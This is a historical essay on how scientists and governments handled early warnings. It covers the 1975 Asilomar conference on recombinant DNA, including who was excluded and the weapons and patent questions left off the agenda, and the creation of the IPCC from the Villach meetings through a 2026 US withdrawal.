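In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy it. That June she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, the 31-year-old microbiologist who taught the course, phoned Berg on June 28 to object. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition," because nobody knew whether one of the viruses in use might cause cancer in people.

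*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the worry at first. He then asked colleagues what they thought, and by the fall he had postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

Working geneticists had raised broader questions before Pollack's phone call. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces Mertz's unease to November 1969, when Jonathan Beckwith and Jim Shapiro at Harvard isolated a single gene and used the occasion to warn the public about the genetic manipulation of human beings. Mertz then took a course taught by Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, that covered the eugenic and military uses of such techniques. These broader questions played a modest part in what followed. They made Mertz more willing to give up her project, but the fear of spreading cancer stopped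 Berg's.

Berg encountered the wider questions that summer at a school for young biologists in Sicily, where about 80 people argued over genetic engineering one evening until midnight. In a 1978 book on the controversy, which Cobb quotes, John Lear wrote that ethics dominated and that Berg wanted to discuss health hazards but "couldn't get a word in edgewise." Cobb finds two factual errors by Lear on the next page of the book. Berg recalled, in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, that people debated both the hazards and the prospects. If Lear is right, Berg preferred to talk about safety three years before he had a committee to protect, so the preference looks more like habit than strategy.

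Berg asked Pollack to help organize a conference on the hazards of tumor viruses. About 100 scientists attended it at Asilomar in January 1973. Pollack proposed participants and co-edited the proceedings, which don't mention recombinant DNA experiments. They do record Francis Black of Yale saying that five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and now directed Cold Spring Harbor, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work.

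Five months later, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and got bacteria to copy the result. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the dangers. Yi writes that younger scientists were raising broad social questions. But in their letter to the National Academy of Sciences, Singer and Söll warned of hazards to laboratory workers and public health, and asked for a committee to study them.

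The Academy put Berg in charge. He chose six other scientists, who met at MIT in April 1974. When Cohen asked to join, Lear reports, Berg told him that the group would consist of cancer researchers. Cohen threatened to write a letter of his own, and Berg then invited him to sign the committee's. So even among molecular biologists, defining the danger as cancer determined who sat on the committee.

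In the Berg letter of July 1974, eleven scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes that meeting as one of "involved scientists," a phrase that did much to determine who was invited.

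### What became of Pollack and Mertz

Neither Pollack nor Mertz appears in Fredrickson's list of attendees at the 1975 conference. Pollack's warning had started the process, and his work on the 1973 meeting gave him reason to expect a part in the next one. Three other scientists from Cold Spring Harbor attended. Neither Fredrickson nor Cobb explains Pollack's absence or records a decision to leave him out, so his case does not meet the three-part test for sidelining. He is also a poor example for the critics, because he worried that a microbe might escape, and the Berg letter raised almost exactly the same concern.

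Mertz withdrew from recombinant DNA work. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that *Eco*RI, an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaves matching sticky ends, so almost anyone could join two pieces. She used the method to combine SV40 with a plasmid, then sterilized the product in an autoclave instead of putting it into bacteria. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) quotes her as saying later, "I didn't want to be the person who went ahead and created a monster." She thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was to its benefit. After her doctorate she left for England to study tumor viruses by other methods.

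Her withdrawal is closest to declining a seat, although nobody had offered her one and a graduate student could hardly have expected an offer. Her views were also less settled than the withdrawal suggests. When Boyer, Cohen and her fellow student John Morrow got bacteria to copy frog DNA in 1973, she wrote to a colleague, "Think of the possibilities."

### Setting the agenda at Asilomar

About 150 people came to Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg took suggestions but drew up the final list of participants. Leber found that most were molecular biologists, followed by researchers in neighboring fields, with 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. Fredrickson's list includes people from Merck, General Electric and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) also mentions representatives of companies and government agencies.

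The National Academy of Sciences' printed program, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), gave David Baltimore of MIT twenty minutes on the first morning to explain the meeting's history, aim and task. He ruled out the genetic engineering of human beings, whose ethical and political complications might obscure the discussion of biohazards. He also ruled out the subject of war. He called the technique "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare," but said the meeting "is not designed to deal with that question."

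The remaining question was how to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. It mostly didn't go to people who handled dangerous germs for a living, though Abbott's account of how professions compete suggests it would. Ephraim Anderson, a British public health bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad." Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, felt the lack of ecologists with a global point of view. Molecular biologists had narrowed the question to safety and then answered it largely without the safety professions, which supports the critics more strongly than the omission of ethics alone.

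An alarmed participant could still influence how the narrow question was answered. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, worked with hybrid viruses that carried SV40 genes. In 1971 he was reluctant to share samples unless recipients acknowledged the hazard and agreed to take precautions, and Watson listed ways of forcing him to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples but persuaded the NIH to require a signed agreement, which some researchers then ignored. At Asilomar he refused to sign the report of the working group on animal viruses and submitted his own minority report. He wanted researchers to wait for vectors (the carriers that take DNA into a cell) that were safe at least in theory. A day later the group moved partway toward his position and issued a unanimous report that endorsed both secure laboratories and safer organisms.

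The organizers did let outsiders speak. On the last evening Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He said that was a social decision. Roger Dworkin, another lawyer, described their liability if someone got hurt, and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. He defends the conference, so his account is good evidence that the scientists were thinking about their autonomy. The organizers stayed up that night to write a statement.

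Only four or five people voted against it the next day. They included Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted without the kind of restrictions proposed, and Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law. Some of the best-known insiders thought the rules threatened their freedom, so the vote does not fit a simple picture of insiders protecting it.

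### The missing sentence about weapons

Richard Novick, who chaired the Plasmid Working Group, campaigned against biological weapons. His group finished its report on the eve of the conference and ended it by arguing that military applications might be the greatest potential hazard. The group wanted the conference to declare that building altered microbes for any military purpose should be "expressly prohibited by international treaty." According to Cobb, this text apparently prompted Baltimore's opening remarks.

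The organizers left the Plasmid Working Group's text out of their statement. In the final session, according to Wright's study of the tapes, which Cobb quotes, some participants tried repeatedly to insert a sentence saying that certain experiments were too dangerous to perform under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted. When someone asked what had happened to the working group's text, Baltimore replied, "That was a conscious decision." He said the meeting had split over whether the question was philosophical or practical, and that a number of people had told the organizers it concerned the right of free inquiry. Berg then proposed saying that there was "a class of experiments that should not be done at all" with the containment then available. The amendment passed with few dissenters. It did not mention weapons or a treaty, and it allowed for the same experiments to be done later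 with better containment.

This is the clearest case of narrowing in this history, because the organizers explained on tape what they had removed and why. They said the subject divided people whose agreement they needed by noon. They would have left out the same subject whether they wanted to keep control or to reach a consensus, but the tape more directly supports the consensus explanation.

The omission mattered because rules for preventing accidents do nothing to stop a government that is engineering microbes on purpose. The Soviet Union had started such a program, FERMENT, before the conference met. Cobb writes that it later succeeded in applying recombinant DNA to weapons.

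It is harder to say what Novick's sentence would have changed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, came into force a month after Asilomar. An official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Baltimore by phone that it already covered new weapons, and in 1980 the parties to the convention agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. Governments had adopted more or less the ban that the group wanted, but the Soviet program continued, and a sentence from 150 biologists would not have stopped it. The conference might have done more good by asking how anyone would detect a violation, but it had nobody on its schedule to lead that discussion.

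Matthew Meselson of Harvard could have led it. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, and his friendship with Henry Kissinger had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. Cobb found no mention of Asilomar in Meselson's papers, and apparently nothing in Berg's about inviting him. With no known invitation, refusal or veto, his case fits none of the five outcomes. Meselson had not publicly warned about this technique either. When Francis Crick consulted him about biological weapons in 1968, he described existing weapons but did not mention genetic engineering. His absence looks like an oversight, though such an oversight is easier to make when weapons are off the agenda.

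### Science for the People

Science for the People was an organization of left-wing scientists, strong around Boston, that opposed military and commercial control of research. On the third morning of the conference, participants received a letter from its genetic engineering group. *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* came from nine scientists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, including Ausubel and Beckwith, so a lack of credentials can't explain their exclusion. They wrote that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone," and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Sydney Brenner, the British biologist on the organizing committee, recalled that "most people just read and threw away" the letter, and he regretted that the nine scientists weren't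 there.

The signers' absences had different causes. Krimsky and Lear agree that Berg invited Beckwith, who declined to attend. Cobb reports that Jonathan King of MIT called the idea of sending the only left-winger among 150 participants "a set-up." It is unclear whether anyone invited King, but his remark suggests he would have refused. His objection deserves some weight. Beckwith would have had to accept the same agenda as everyone else, but it let the other participants discuss what worried them and excluded much of what worried him. A single critic would also have made the meeting look balanced without being able to change the result.

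Signer comes closest to being sidelined. Donald Brown, who chaired the working group on DNA from higher organisms, asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms. Signer replied by proposing a discussion of eugenics and of who controls the direction of research. The organizers considered inviting him but didn't, although he was a biologist at a leading university and had been warning about these uses since before the Berg letter. Yi does not cite a document that gives their reason, but the critics' theory predicts that someone who gives a political answer to a technical question will not be invited.

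Their theory would be more convincing if the organizers had applied their own standard evenly. Berg pressed the immunologist Niels Jerne to join the organizing committee. When Jerne protested that he lacked competence in the field, Berg told him that firsthand knowledge of the technology wasn't necessary and that what counted was "wisdom, good judgment and an appreciation of the issues", which Signer could also have offered. Jerne never took up the work. He told Berg he had been ill, but a colleague remembered him saying that the whole thing was wrong because scientists should be free to follow their curiosity. So opponents of regulation could be absent from the process just as supporters could.

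Two senior scientists took the wider objections further. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at Caltech, attended Asilomar and, by Fredrickson's account, was among those who favored caution. He was heard but lost the argument. He came to worry less about leaks than about evolution, since the technique let genes pass freely between bacteria and higher organisms. He later wrote with Wright about military interest in recombinant DNA. Erwin Chargaff, whose work on the pairing of DNA's bases had helped lead to the double helix, was not at the conference. In 1976 he attacked the research in a letter to Science, the leading American journal, arguing that nobody could recall a new form of life once it was loose. By then the NIH committee was responsible for the hazard, so he came too late to count as an early alarmist, and nobody silenced him. Critics could publish their objections,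 but this did not give them a vote on the rules. The Federation of American Scientists had also given its newsletter over to the dispute that April, and FAS's *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) sorted opinion into "three schools of thought."

### The committee and its rules

The NIH formed its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, as the Berg letter had asked. The committee first met on February 28, 1975, the day after Asilomar ended, and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* describes the committee's members as fifteen directors of biomedical research. Park and Thacher, writing in the same organization's magazine, add that most of them already used recombinant DNA or planned to, and that some of the committee's advisers had direct commercial interests in it.

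These sources are hostile, but a friendly one, LeRoy Walters, agrees on the main point. Walters, an ethicist who later served three terms on the committee, calls its first version "predominantly scientific" in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The NIH added members of the public in late 1978. Sidney Udenfriend, a committee member who directed the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, predicted "brush fires" if communities got a say in biohazards. He feared that outsiders who could question this work would go on to question other things.

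Outsiders still had some effect. In August 1975 members of Science for the People, which had stayed away from Asilomar, used the Asilomar statement to criticize the committee that was supposed to carry it out. They attacked an early draft of the guidelines as a retreat from earlier, stricter positions. By the organization's own account, the committee was told to reconsider, and it adopted a new text that December.

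The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. As Leber explains, they combined physical barriers with biological ones, meaning weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The physical barriers came in four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good working habits. P2 added limits on access and safety cabinets for procedures that produce a lot of spray. P3 required a controlled area with lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air would leak inward. P4 was a sealed building or wing with airlocks, filtered exhaust and showers for people leaving.

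The narrowing shows in the scale, which ranks an experiment by how much harm an escaped organism might do and how difficult escape should be made. The rating doesn't depend on the experiment's purpose or on who would own the product, so a project to make insulin could get the same rating as a project to make a weapon.

### Patents

Money was also missing from the agenda. In May 1974 the New York Times reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who handled patents at Stanford, saw the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Cohen submitted a description of the invention on June 24, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford filed the patent application that November, during the moratorium.

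Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and he knew about Stanford's patent application before the Asilomar conference. On January 23, 1975, Morrow wrote to Berg to complain about being left out as an inventor. Another co-author, Robert Helling, protested that a fair list also had to include Mertz. According to Yi, Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the safety talks. Most participants did not hear about the application. Helling asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, and Cohen refused to discuss it. In April 1976, Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique.

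The organizers did not necessarily narrow the question to protect profits. Berg disliked the patent, and Cohen, who had the most direct interest in it, voted against the final statement and maintained that he would not profit personally. But people judging how dangerous the technique was did not know that two of its developers were behind an application to patent it, and any ordinary standard of disclosure would have required telling them.

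Leaving out commerce also weakened the rules. The NIH guidelines bound laboratories with federal money, but private companies could ignore them. In March 1977 an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union told a forum at the National Academy that the guidelines were ludicrous as protection for workers in industry. Stanford suggested that it could require companies to follow them as a condition of a patent license. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified and kept working with the results after they learned of the breach. If the 1975 conference had put labor unions and companies on its agenda, participants might have noticed then that the rules would not bind industry.

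### The defense

Berg is the main difficulty for the view that professions push out the people who warn them. He canceled his own experiment, called publicly for a halt to a line of research in which he was a leader, and then ran the conference that replaced the halt with rules. The profession absorbed him about as completely as a profession can. He also lost time to the effort and drew criticism from colleagues, including Watson. The critics can accept all of this, because their claim is about which warnings a profession takes in. But they have to explain why insiders with so much to lose raised the alarm at all, when they could have kept control more easily by saying nothing.

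Fredrickson's defense of the conference rests largely on what people could have known. He asks readers to judge it by the circumstances of 1975, and says that crediting it with the later benefits of the research would be as unfair as blaming it because the imagined hazards never appeared. The scientists had no data, and they had agreed to defer the experiments that would have supplied it. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but he considers these quibbles beside the achievement of an international agreement. He adds that the NIH committee met in public and published its records.

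Any agreement may have required narrowing the question. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) reproduces an opinion piece that reports a later consensus that the conference succeeded only because its organizers deliberately kept to safety. Krimsky concedes that taking nominations from health, environmental and labor groups, as he recommends, would have risked losing control of the issues. Michael Imperiale, a virologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that they could keep it under control, although he has come to think that researchers shouldn't decide alone.

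This defense works better for the three and a half days at Asilomar than for what came next. A meeting with a deadline has to leave things out, but the NIH committee had no such deadline, and for its first years it still defined the subject much as the conference had. Postponing a question is reasonable if someone later takes it up, but neither Baltimore nor Berg proposed a second meeting on human genetic engineering or on commerce. Baltimore did pursue the weapons question with the arms control agency, which counts in his favor.

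Hurlbut's claim that the closed conference caused public distrust is harder to test. Leading biologists had just announced that their own work might start an epidemic, which would have frightened people no matter who attended Asilomar. The public did react, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have given licensing power to a national commission with a majority of nonscientists. Scientists campaigned against it, and Kennedy withdrew his support, so critics can fairly say that the profession kept its authority. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning of a 50th-anniversary meeting in 2025, still identifies three competing memories of the event: a model of responsibility, a needless injury to science, and an elitist attempt to escape oversight.

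Berg's later conduct gives the third memory some support. He traveled the country arguing against local restrictions, and told a California legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to a bill that would have permanently required rules at least as strict as the NIH's. He had changed his mind about the danger as safe experiments accumulated, which is a respectable reason. Still, he wanted scientists to be able to relax the rules as well as write them. Walters recalls that in 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organizers supported proposals to abolish the NIH committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the guidelines further but kept the committee.

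## The view that governments want bodies that answer to them: the start of the IPCC

Climate scientists kept less control than the biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, who wrote the first rules themselves. In 1986 climate scientists had a small international panel of independent experts, but within about two years governments had a much larger panel, the IPCC, whose members were states. This case best supports the view that governments push independent experts aside once following their advice could become expensive, because governments want the advisory body to answer to them. A bibliography on Open Philanthropy's website summarizes one scholar's version of this view, in which the purpose of the IPCC was to "reassert governmental control" over the science.

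The main evidence comes from a history by Shardul Agrawala, a Princeton researcher who had worked for the IPCC as an analyst in 1994 and 1995. In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) singles out the first word of the panel's name, "intergovernmental," as striking and traces it to an argument among American agencies.

### Villach, 1985

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions sponsored a series of meetings on the greenhouse effect in Villach, Austria. The first two belong to governments, while the third was a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. Their October 1985 conference brought together 89 scientists from 29 countries and the three sponsors. The participants concluded that in the first half of the 21st century the world would warm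 more than it ever had in human history. They said governments could strongly affect the rate of warming through their energy and fossil fuel policies. They also asked the sponsors to form a small task force and, if necessary, to start considering a global treaty.

The science behind this was mostly old. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach conference's findings with earlier assessments and found little difference. An American report had already estimated in 1979 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The participants were impressed by the combined effect of other gases, such as methane and chlorofluorocarbons, which could bring the equivalent of a doubling forward to about 2030. Researchers had published on these gases before, but many of the engineers and biologists at the conference had not worked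 on climate and found the date alarming.

The call for policy was new. Thomas Malone, who had chaired a cautious American assessment in 1983 and advised Congress against panic in 1984, told the conference that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start drafting a treaty. Franz gives two reasons for the group's boldness. First, governments had adopted a treaty on the ozone layer that March, so a global agreement no longer seemed hopeless. Second, the scientists attended in a personal capacity. Many of them worked for governments, but the organizers asked them to set aside their national perspectives, and no ministry had to approve what they wrote.

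### A panel of six

The sponsors took the advice about a task force. In July 1986 they set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two of its six members. The members included Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who had directed the scientific report that the Villach conference relied on; Syukuro Manabe, who had run some of the first computer simulations of greenhouse warming; and Gordon Goodman, director of the Beijer Institute in Sweden.

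Agrawala considers the group poorly designed, though its members' credentials were impeccable. It had no budget, and nobody had specified which questions it should answer. It did not have to report to any government, or even to the governing bodies of the organizations that had created it. One observer compared the six members to private consultants for the heads of the three sponsors. Bolin later told Agrawala that he had been ambivalent about the work because the group had "no money and no muscle." Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, agree that it was underfunded and arguably too far from policymaking to be effective.

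So the group was independent, but largely because nobody with power had a stake in it. Governments passed over a weak institution, and some of its own members could see why. This weakens the simplest form of the argument about control, that governments took over a working institution that was about to change energy policy.

### The compromise in Washington

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who directed UNEP, wanted a climate treaty immediately. He had just helped bring about the ozone treaty and hoped to repeat that success. After Villach he wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. The board that coordinated climate policy among federal agencies debated the reply during 1986.

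Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later wrote an insiders' history of these events, *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*. They report that most of the agencies on the board opposed negotiating a treaty. Senior officials thought the evidence was contradictory and incomplete and that any action would probably be expensive. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was inadequate because it was "not prepared by government officials."

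The objection concerned whom the authors had spoken for, not their competence and hardly their employers, since many of them were on government payrolls. In Gieryn's terms this is an unusual kind of boundary work, because the department was separating official science from unofficial science rather than science from non-science. Agrawala also suspects a less principled motive. In the early 1980s the department had been preparing its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach meetings for scientists, some of whom preferred Villach. Its officials had also tried to promote their assessment at the 1985 conference, without much success.

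The EPA and the State Department supported a treaty but suggested that governments first prepare an international assessment, since the evidence was in dispute and a similar exercise had helped build agreement on ozone. All the agencies could accept this. The Department of Energy would get official experts, the White House would get a reason to postpone decisions, and the EPA and the State Department would get a process that might persuade other governments to negotiate. The United States therefore proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. Hecht and Tirpak acknowledge that some agencies saw the assessment as a way to "buy time."

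Their account may be biased, because they worked for an agency that had lost the argument over an immediate treaty, and Hecht had helped write one of the early proposals for the new panel. But they had no obvious reason to invent the Department of Energy's complaint, and Franz also reports that department officials returned from Villach complaining loudly that the group was not representative enough to dictate international action.

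The episode supports the view that governments want bodies that answer to them, but the government agencies involved had opposite aims. Agencies that wanted to slow the alarmists down chose the same design as those that agreed with them. In *Origin and Design*, a later scholarly review, Skodvin concludes that American politics seem to have been decisive and that the United States probably wanted more control over any decisions about cutting emissions. She also stresses a second motive, making the conclusions credible to countries that had taken no part in earlier assessments. Bolin shared this aim. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust reports their own people had not worked on, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?"

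### Limiting Tolba

The WMO was the obvious choice to run a scientific assessment, but it lacked expertise in economics and policy, so the Americans needed UNEP too. UNEP's director, Tolba, had antagonized some close US allies in Latin America during the ozone negotiations, and American officials did not want him to control climate policy as tightly. Agrawala writes that both the United States and the WMO reportedly tried to stop Tolba from "capturing" the subject. The WMO and UNEP therefore sponsored the panel jointly.

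Tolba comes closer to being sidelined than any of the Villach scientists. His warning led directly to the IPCC, since Hecht and Tirpak say that UNEP's campaign for a treaty triggered its creation. He could expect a leading role after his success with ozone. But the evidence that anyone decided to sideline him is weak, because Agrawala qualifies his account with "reportedly" and cites no document in which anyone proposed joint sponsorship as a way to contain Tolba.

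Tolba still had influence over the panel. He gave the opening address at its first session in November 1988, under the title "Warming: Warning," and told the delegates to consider three working groups, on science, impacts and policy responses. Most national delegations agreed, and the IPCC still has three groups. He lost more influence in 1990, when the UN General Assembly set up a separate committee, above both UNEP and the WMO, to negotiate the climate treaty. By then, limiting Tolba's influence was no longer the main issue. Pearce and Mahony attribute the change to developing countries, which feared that the West would use its dominance of climate science to dictate policy.

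### Did governments want to silence Bellagio and Toronto?

In a popular version of the story, independent scientists demanded limits on warming and cuts in emissions, and frightened governments responded by creating the IPCC. The scientists did make these demands. Goodman obtained money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the fall of 1987, which he planned with George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center and Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund. About 50 experts met in Villach to discuss the effects of warming, and a smaller group met in Bellagio, Italy, to discuss policy.

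The Bellagio group proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea level rise to between 20 and 50 millimeters per decade. The temperature limit came mainly from estimates of how fast tree species can migrate as the climate shifts. The group then calculated that even a limit of 0.2°C per decade would require cutting emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide by 50 to 66 percent. Meeting the 0.1°C limit could also require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 66 percent, which the group thought impossible without burning much less fossil fuel.

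Agrawala doubts that anyone could derive a single threshold for all natural and human systems, and he argues that calling one rate of warming tolerable and another dangerous was a value judgment that scientists were not qualified to make. He also points out that the proposal came from workshops held in the Advisory Group's name, not from the group itself, and that many of its busy members had little control over the workshops.

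In June 1988 the Canadian government hosted a conference in Toronto with 341 delegates, among them politicians, officials, industry representatives, 73 physical scientists and 50 environmental activists. The organizers gave the chairs of its working groups a briefing paper by Jill Jäger, who had edited the Bellagio report. The conference called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 1988 levels by 2005, a figure that Agrawala traces to a small group of energy experts.

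The dates do not fit the popular story.

| Date | Conferences and expert groups | Steps toward the IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Villach conference | |
| 1986 | Advisory Group formed in July | US agencies debate Tolba's letter and propose an intergovernmental mechanism |
| May and June 1987 | | WMO's congress and then its executive council call for a new assessment mechanism |
| September to November 1987 | Workshops in Villach and Bellagio | |
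| March 1988 | | WMO asks governments whether they want to join the panel |
| June 1988 | Toronto conference | |
| November 1988 | | First session of the IPCC |

The executive council asked for an intergovernmental body in a resolution of June 1987, several months before the workshops and a year before Toronto. Skodvin dates the resolution to May, which does not change the order. Agrawala concludes that neither the workshops nor Toronto had any role in the decision to create the IPCC. He was disputing Oppenheimer, who wrote in 1989 that Toronto gave the panel its impetus. The dates therefore rule out both the hostile story and the flattering one, in which the activists inspired the IPCC.

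Franz reports, partly on the word of UNEP's Peter Usher, that the Advisory Group and the 1987 workshops made governments distrust scientists working outside their control. This distrust cannot explain the resolution, which governments had already passed. It could explain why they took so much interest in the panel afterward, since the WMO's invitation went out four months after Bellagio and the sponsors drew up the panel's terms of reference in the summer of the Toronto conference. The 1985 Villach conference was early enough to have provoked the decision. The most defensible account is therefore that American officials were reacting to scientists who had asked for a treaty, and that no scientists had yet asked for a target.

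### Replacing the panel and keeping Bolin

Officials worked out the details of the new body largely in private. Hecht, the Swedish meteorologist Bo Döös and others at the US National Climate Program Office made one proposal, which borrowed from an intergovernmental panel Döös had known in the 1970s. The American representative at the WMO disliked the idea, and the US government never formally submitted it, but the WMO sent a slightly modified version to governments on March 25, 1988.

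Governments act at the beginning and end of each IPCC assessment, and scientists do most of the work between. Government delegates meet in plenary session to decide what the next reports will cover. Governments and other organizations nominate experts, and the leaders of the working groups choose writing teams from among them. The teams review published research and revise their drafts after comments from other experts and from governments. The delegates then accept the long reports and approve the short summaries for policymakers line by line. Line-by-line approval became a formal rule in 1993. It affects how cautious the summaries are, a problem that critics such as the climate scientist James Hansen have emphasized.

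At first, governments also led the discussion of policy. A settlement reached before the first session gave Britain the chair of the working group on science, the Soviet Union the chair of the group on impacts and the United States the chair of the group on policy responses. The British and Soviet chairs were meteorologists, but the American chair, Fred Bernthal, came from the State Department. Legal experts and negotiators dominated his group. Skodvin cites research according to which the United States used the chair to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that no further action was urgent.

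The delegates chose Bolin to chair the whole panel. Hecht and Tirpak recall that people agreed on him quickly because they respected both his scientific work and his objectivity about policy. He had been part of the earlier effort, serving on the Advisory Group and on the steering committee for the 1987 workshops. By the definitions used for Ruiz and her cable board, the new institution absorbed Bolin, while the Advisory Group lost its place.

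The Advisory Group met for the last time in 1990, though nobody had abolished it. That year, Goodman's institute published the workshop results in four volumes, but the IPCC's first report was much more influential. Goodman had done more than Bolin to press for targets, but he had already reached a large audience in another way. Several observers credit him with drafting the climate sections of *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a UN commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Neither Agrawala nor Franz reports that anyone refused Goodman a role in the IPCC.

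The argument about government control explains individual careers poorly here, but it better explains which questions the experts could answer. Bolin's reputation for objectivity and his doubts about the Advisory Group fit the idea that governments kept the moderate and dropped the activist. However, he also had the longest record in international climate assessment, going back to 1970, and would have been a natural choice on experience alone. Unlike the Advisory Group, the new panel let him bring hundreds of colleagues into the work.

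### What the scientists lost and gained

The experts lost the authority to propose a limit. At Bellagio they had named a tolerable rate of warming, and at Toronto a percentage cut in emissions. The IPCC's first report did support starting with measures that governments could justify at once, but the panel came to describe its work as relevant to policy and never prescriptive. In Abbott's terms, governments took jurisdiction over how much warming is too much and left scientists to estimate how much to expect. Government negotiators later set the global temperature goals in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

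If Agrawala is right about value judgments, this was right in principle, since scientists have no special authority to decide how many coastal towns are worth a given amount of coal. But the officials who took over the question were not neutral either. The Americans who chaired the policy group represented the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and powerful fossil fuel lobbies in their country opposed any action. Skodvin sees one benefit in the arrangement. The political argument had no other forum before 1991, so giving it its own working group may have protected the science group from political pressure.

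In return, the scientists gained officials' attention. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental form had educated many bureaucrats about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate, which he considered key to the treaty. Hecht and Tirpak also say that the IPCC's scientific report triggered the negotiations, even though some agencies had supported the assessment in order to delay talks. The number of countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that attended plenary sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

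In June 1992, 154 nations signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. It aimed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate and, in the nearer term, to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. This goal was weaker than the 20 percent cut the Toronto conference had called for, and the United States had made sure that it was not binding. Nations signed partly because the targets had been weakened.

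Agrawala makes a good case that the Advisory Group could not have obtained a treaty, though any answer is guesswork. He thinks the climate science of 1985 was about as strong as the science behind the ozone treaty, and much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when governments signed a convention on it in 1979. But in both earlier cases an influential group of governments already wanted an agreement. No such group existed for climate, where cutting emissions would affect whole economies, and six unpaid advisers with no link to any ministry had no means of creating one. Ripert's account is plausible for the same reason. However, he was praising a process in which he had played a large part, and the hot summer of 1988 and the success on ozone were also pushing governments toward a treaty.

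### The American withdrawal and the deadlock of 2026

In January 2026 the United States, which had done more than any other government to make the panel intergovernmental, announced that it would withdraw. The decision counts against the view that governments control what the IPCC says. Members can object to any line of a summary, and the administration would have had less reason to give up that power if it could have counted on the panel to produce convenient conclusions.

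American scientists may still take part after the withdrawal, since organizations other than governments can nominate authors. The American Geophysical Union's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* describes an alliance of American academic institutions, hosted by the scientific society, that handles nominations for the current cycle of reports. But scientists who take part this way are authors, not delegates, and cannot vote on a budget or a schedule.

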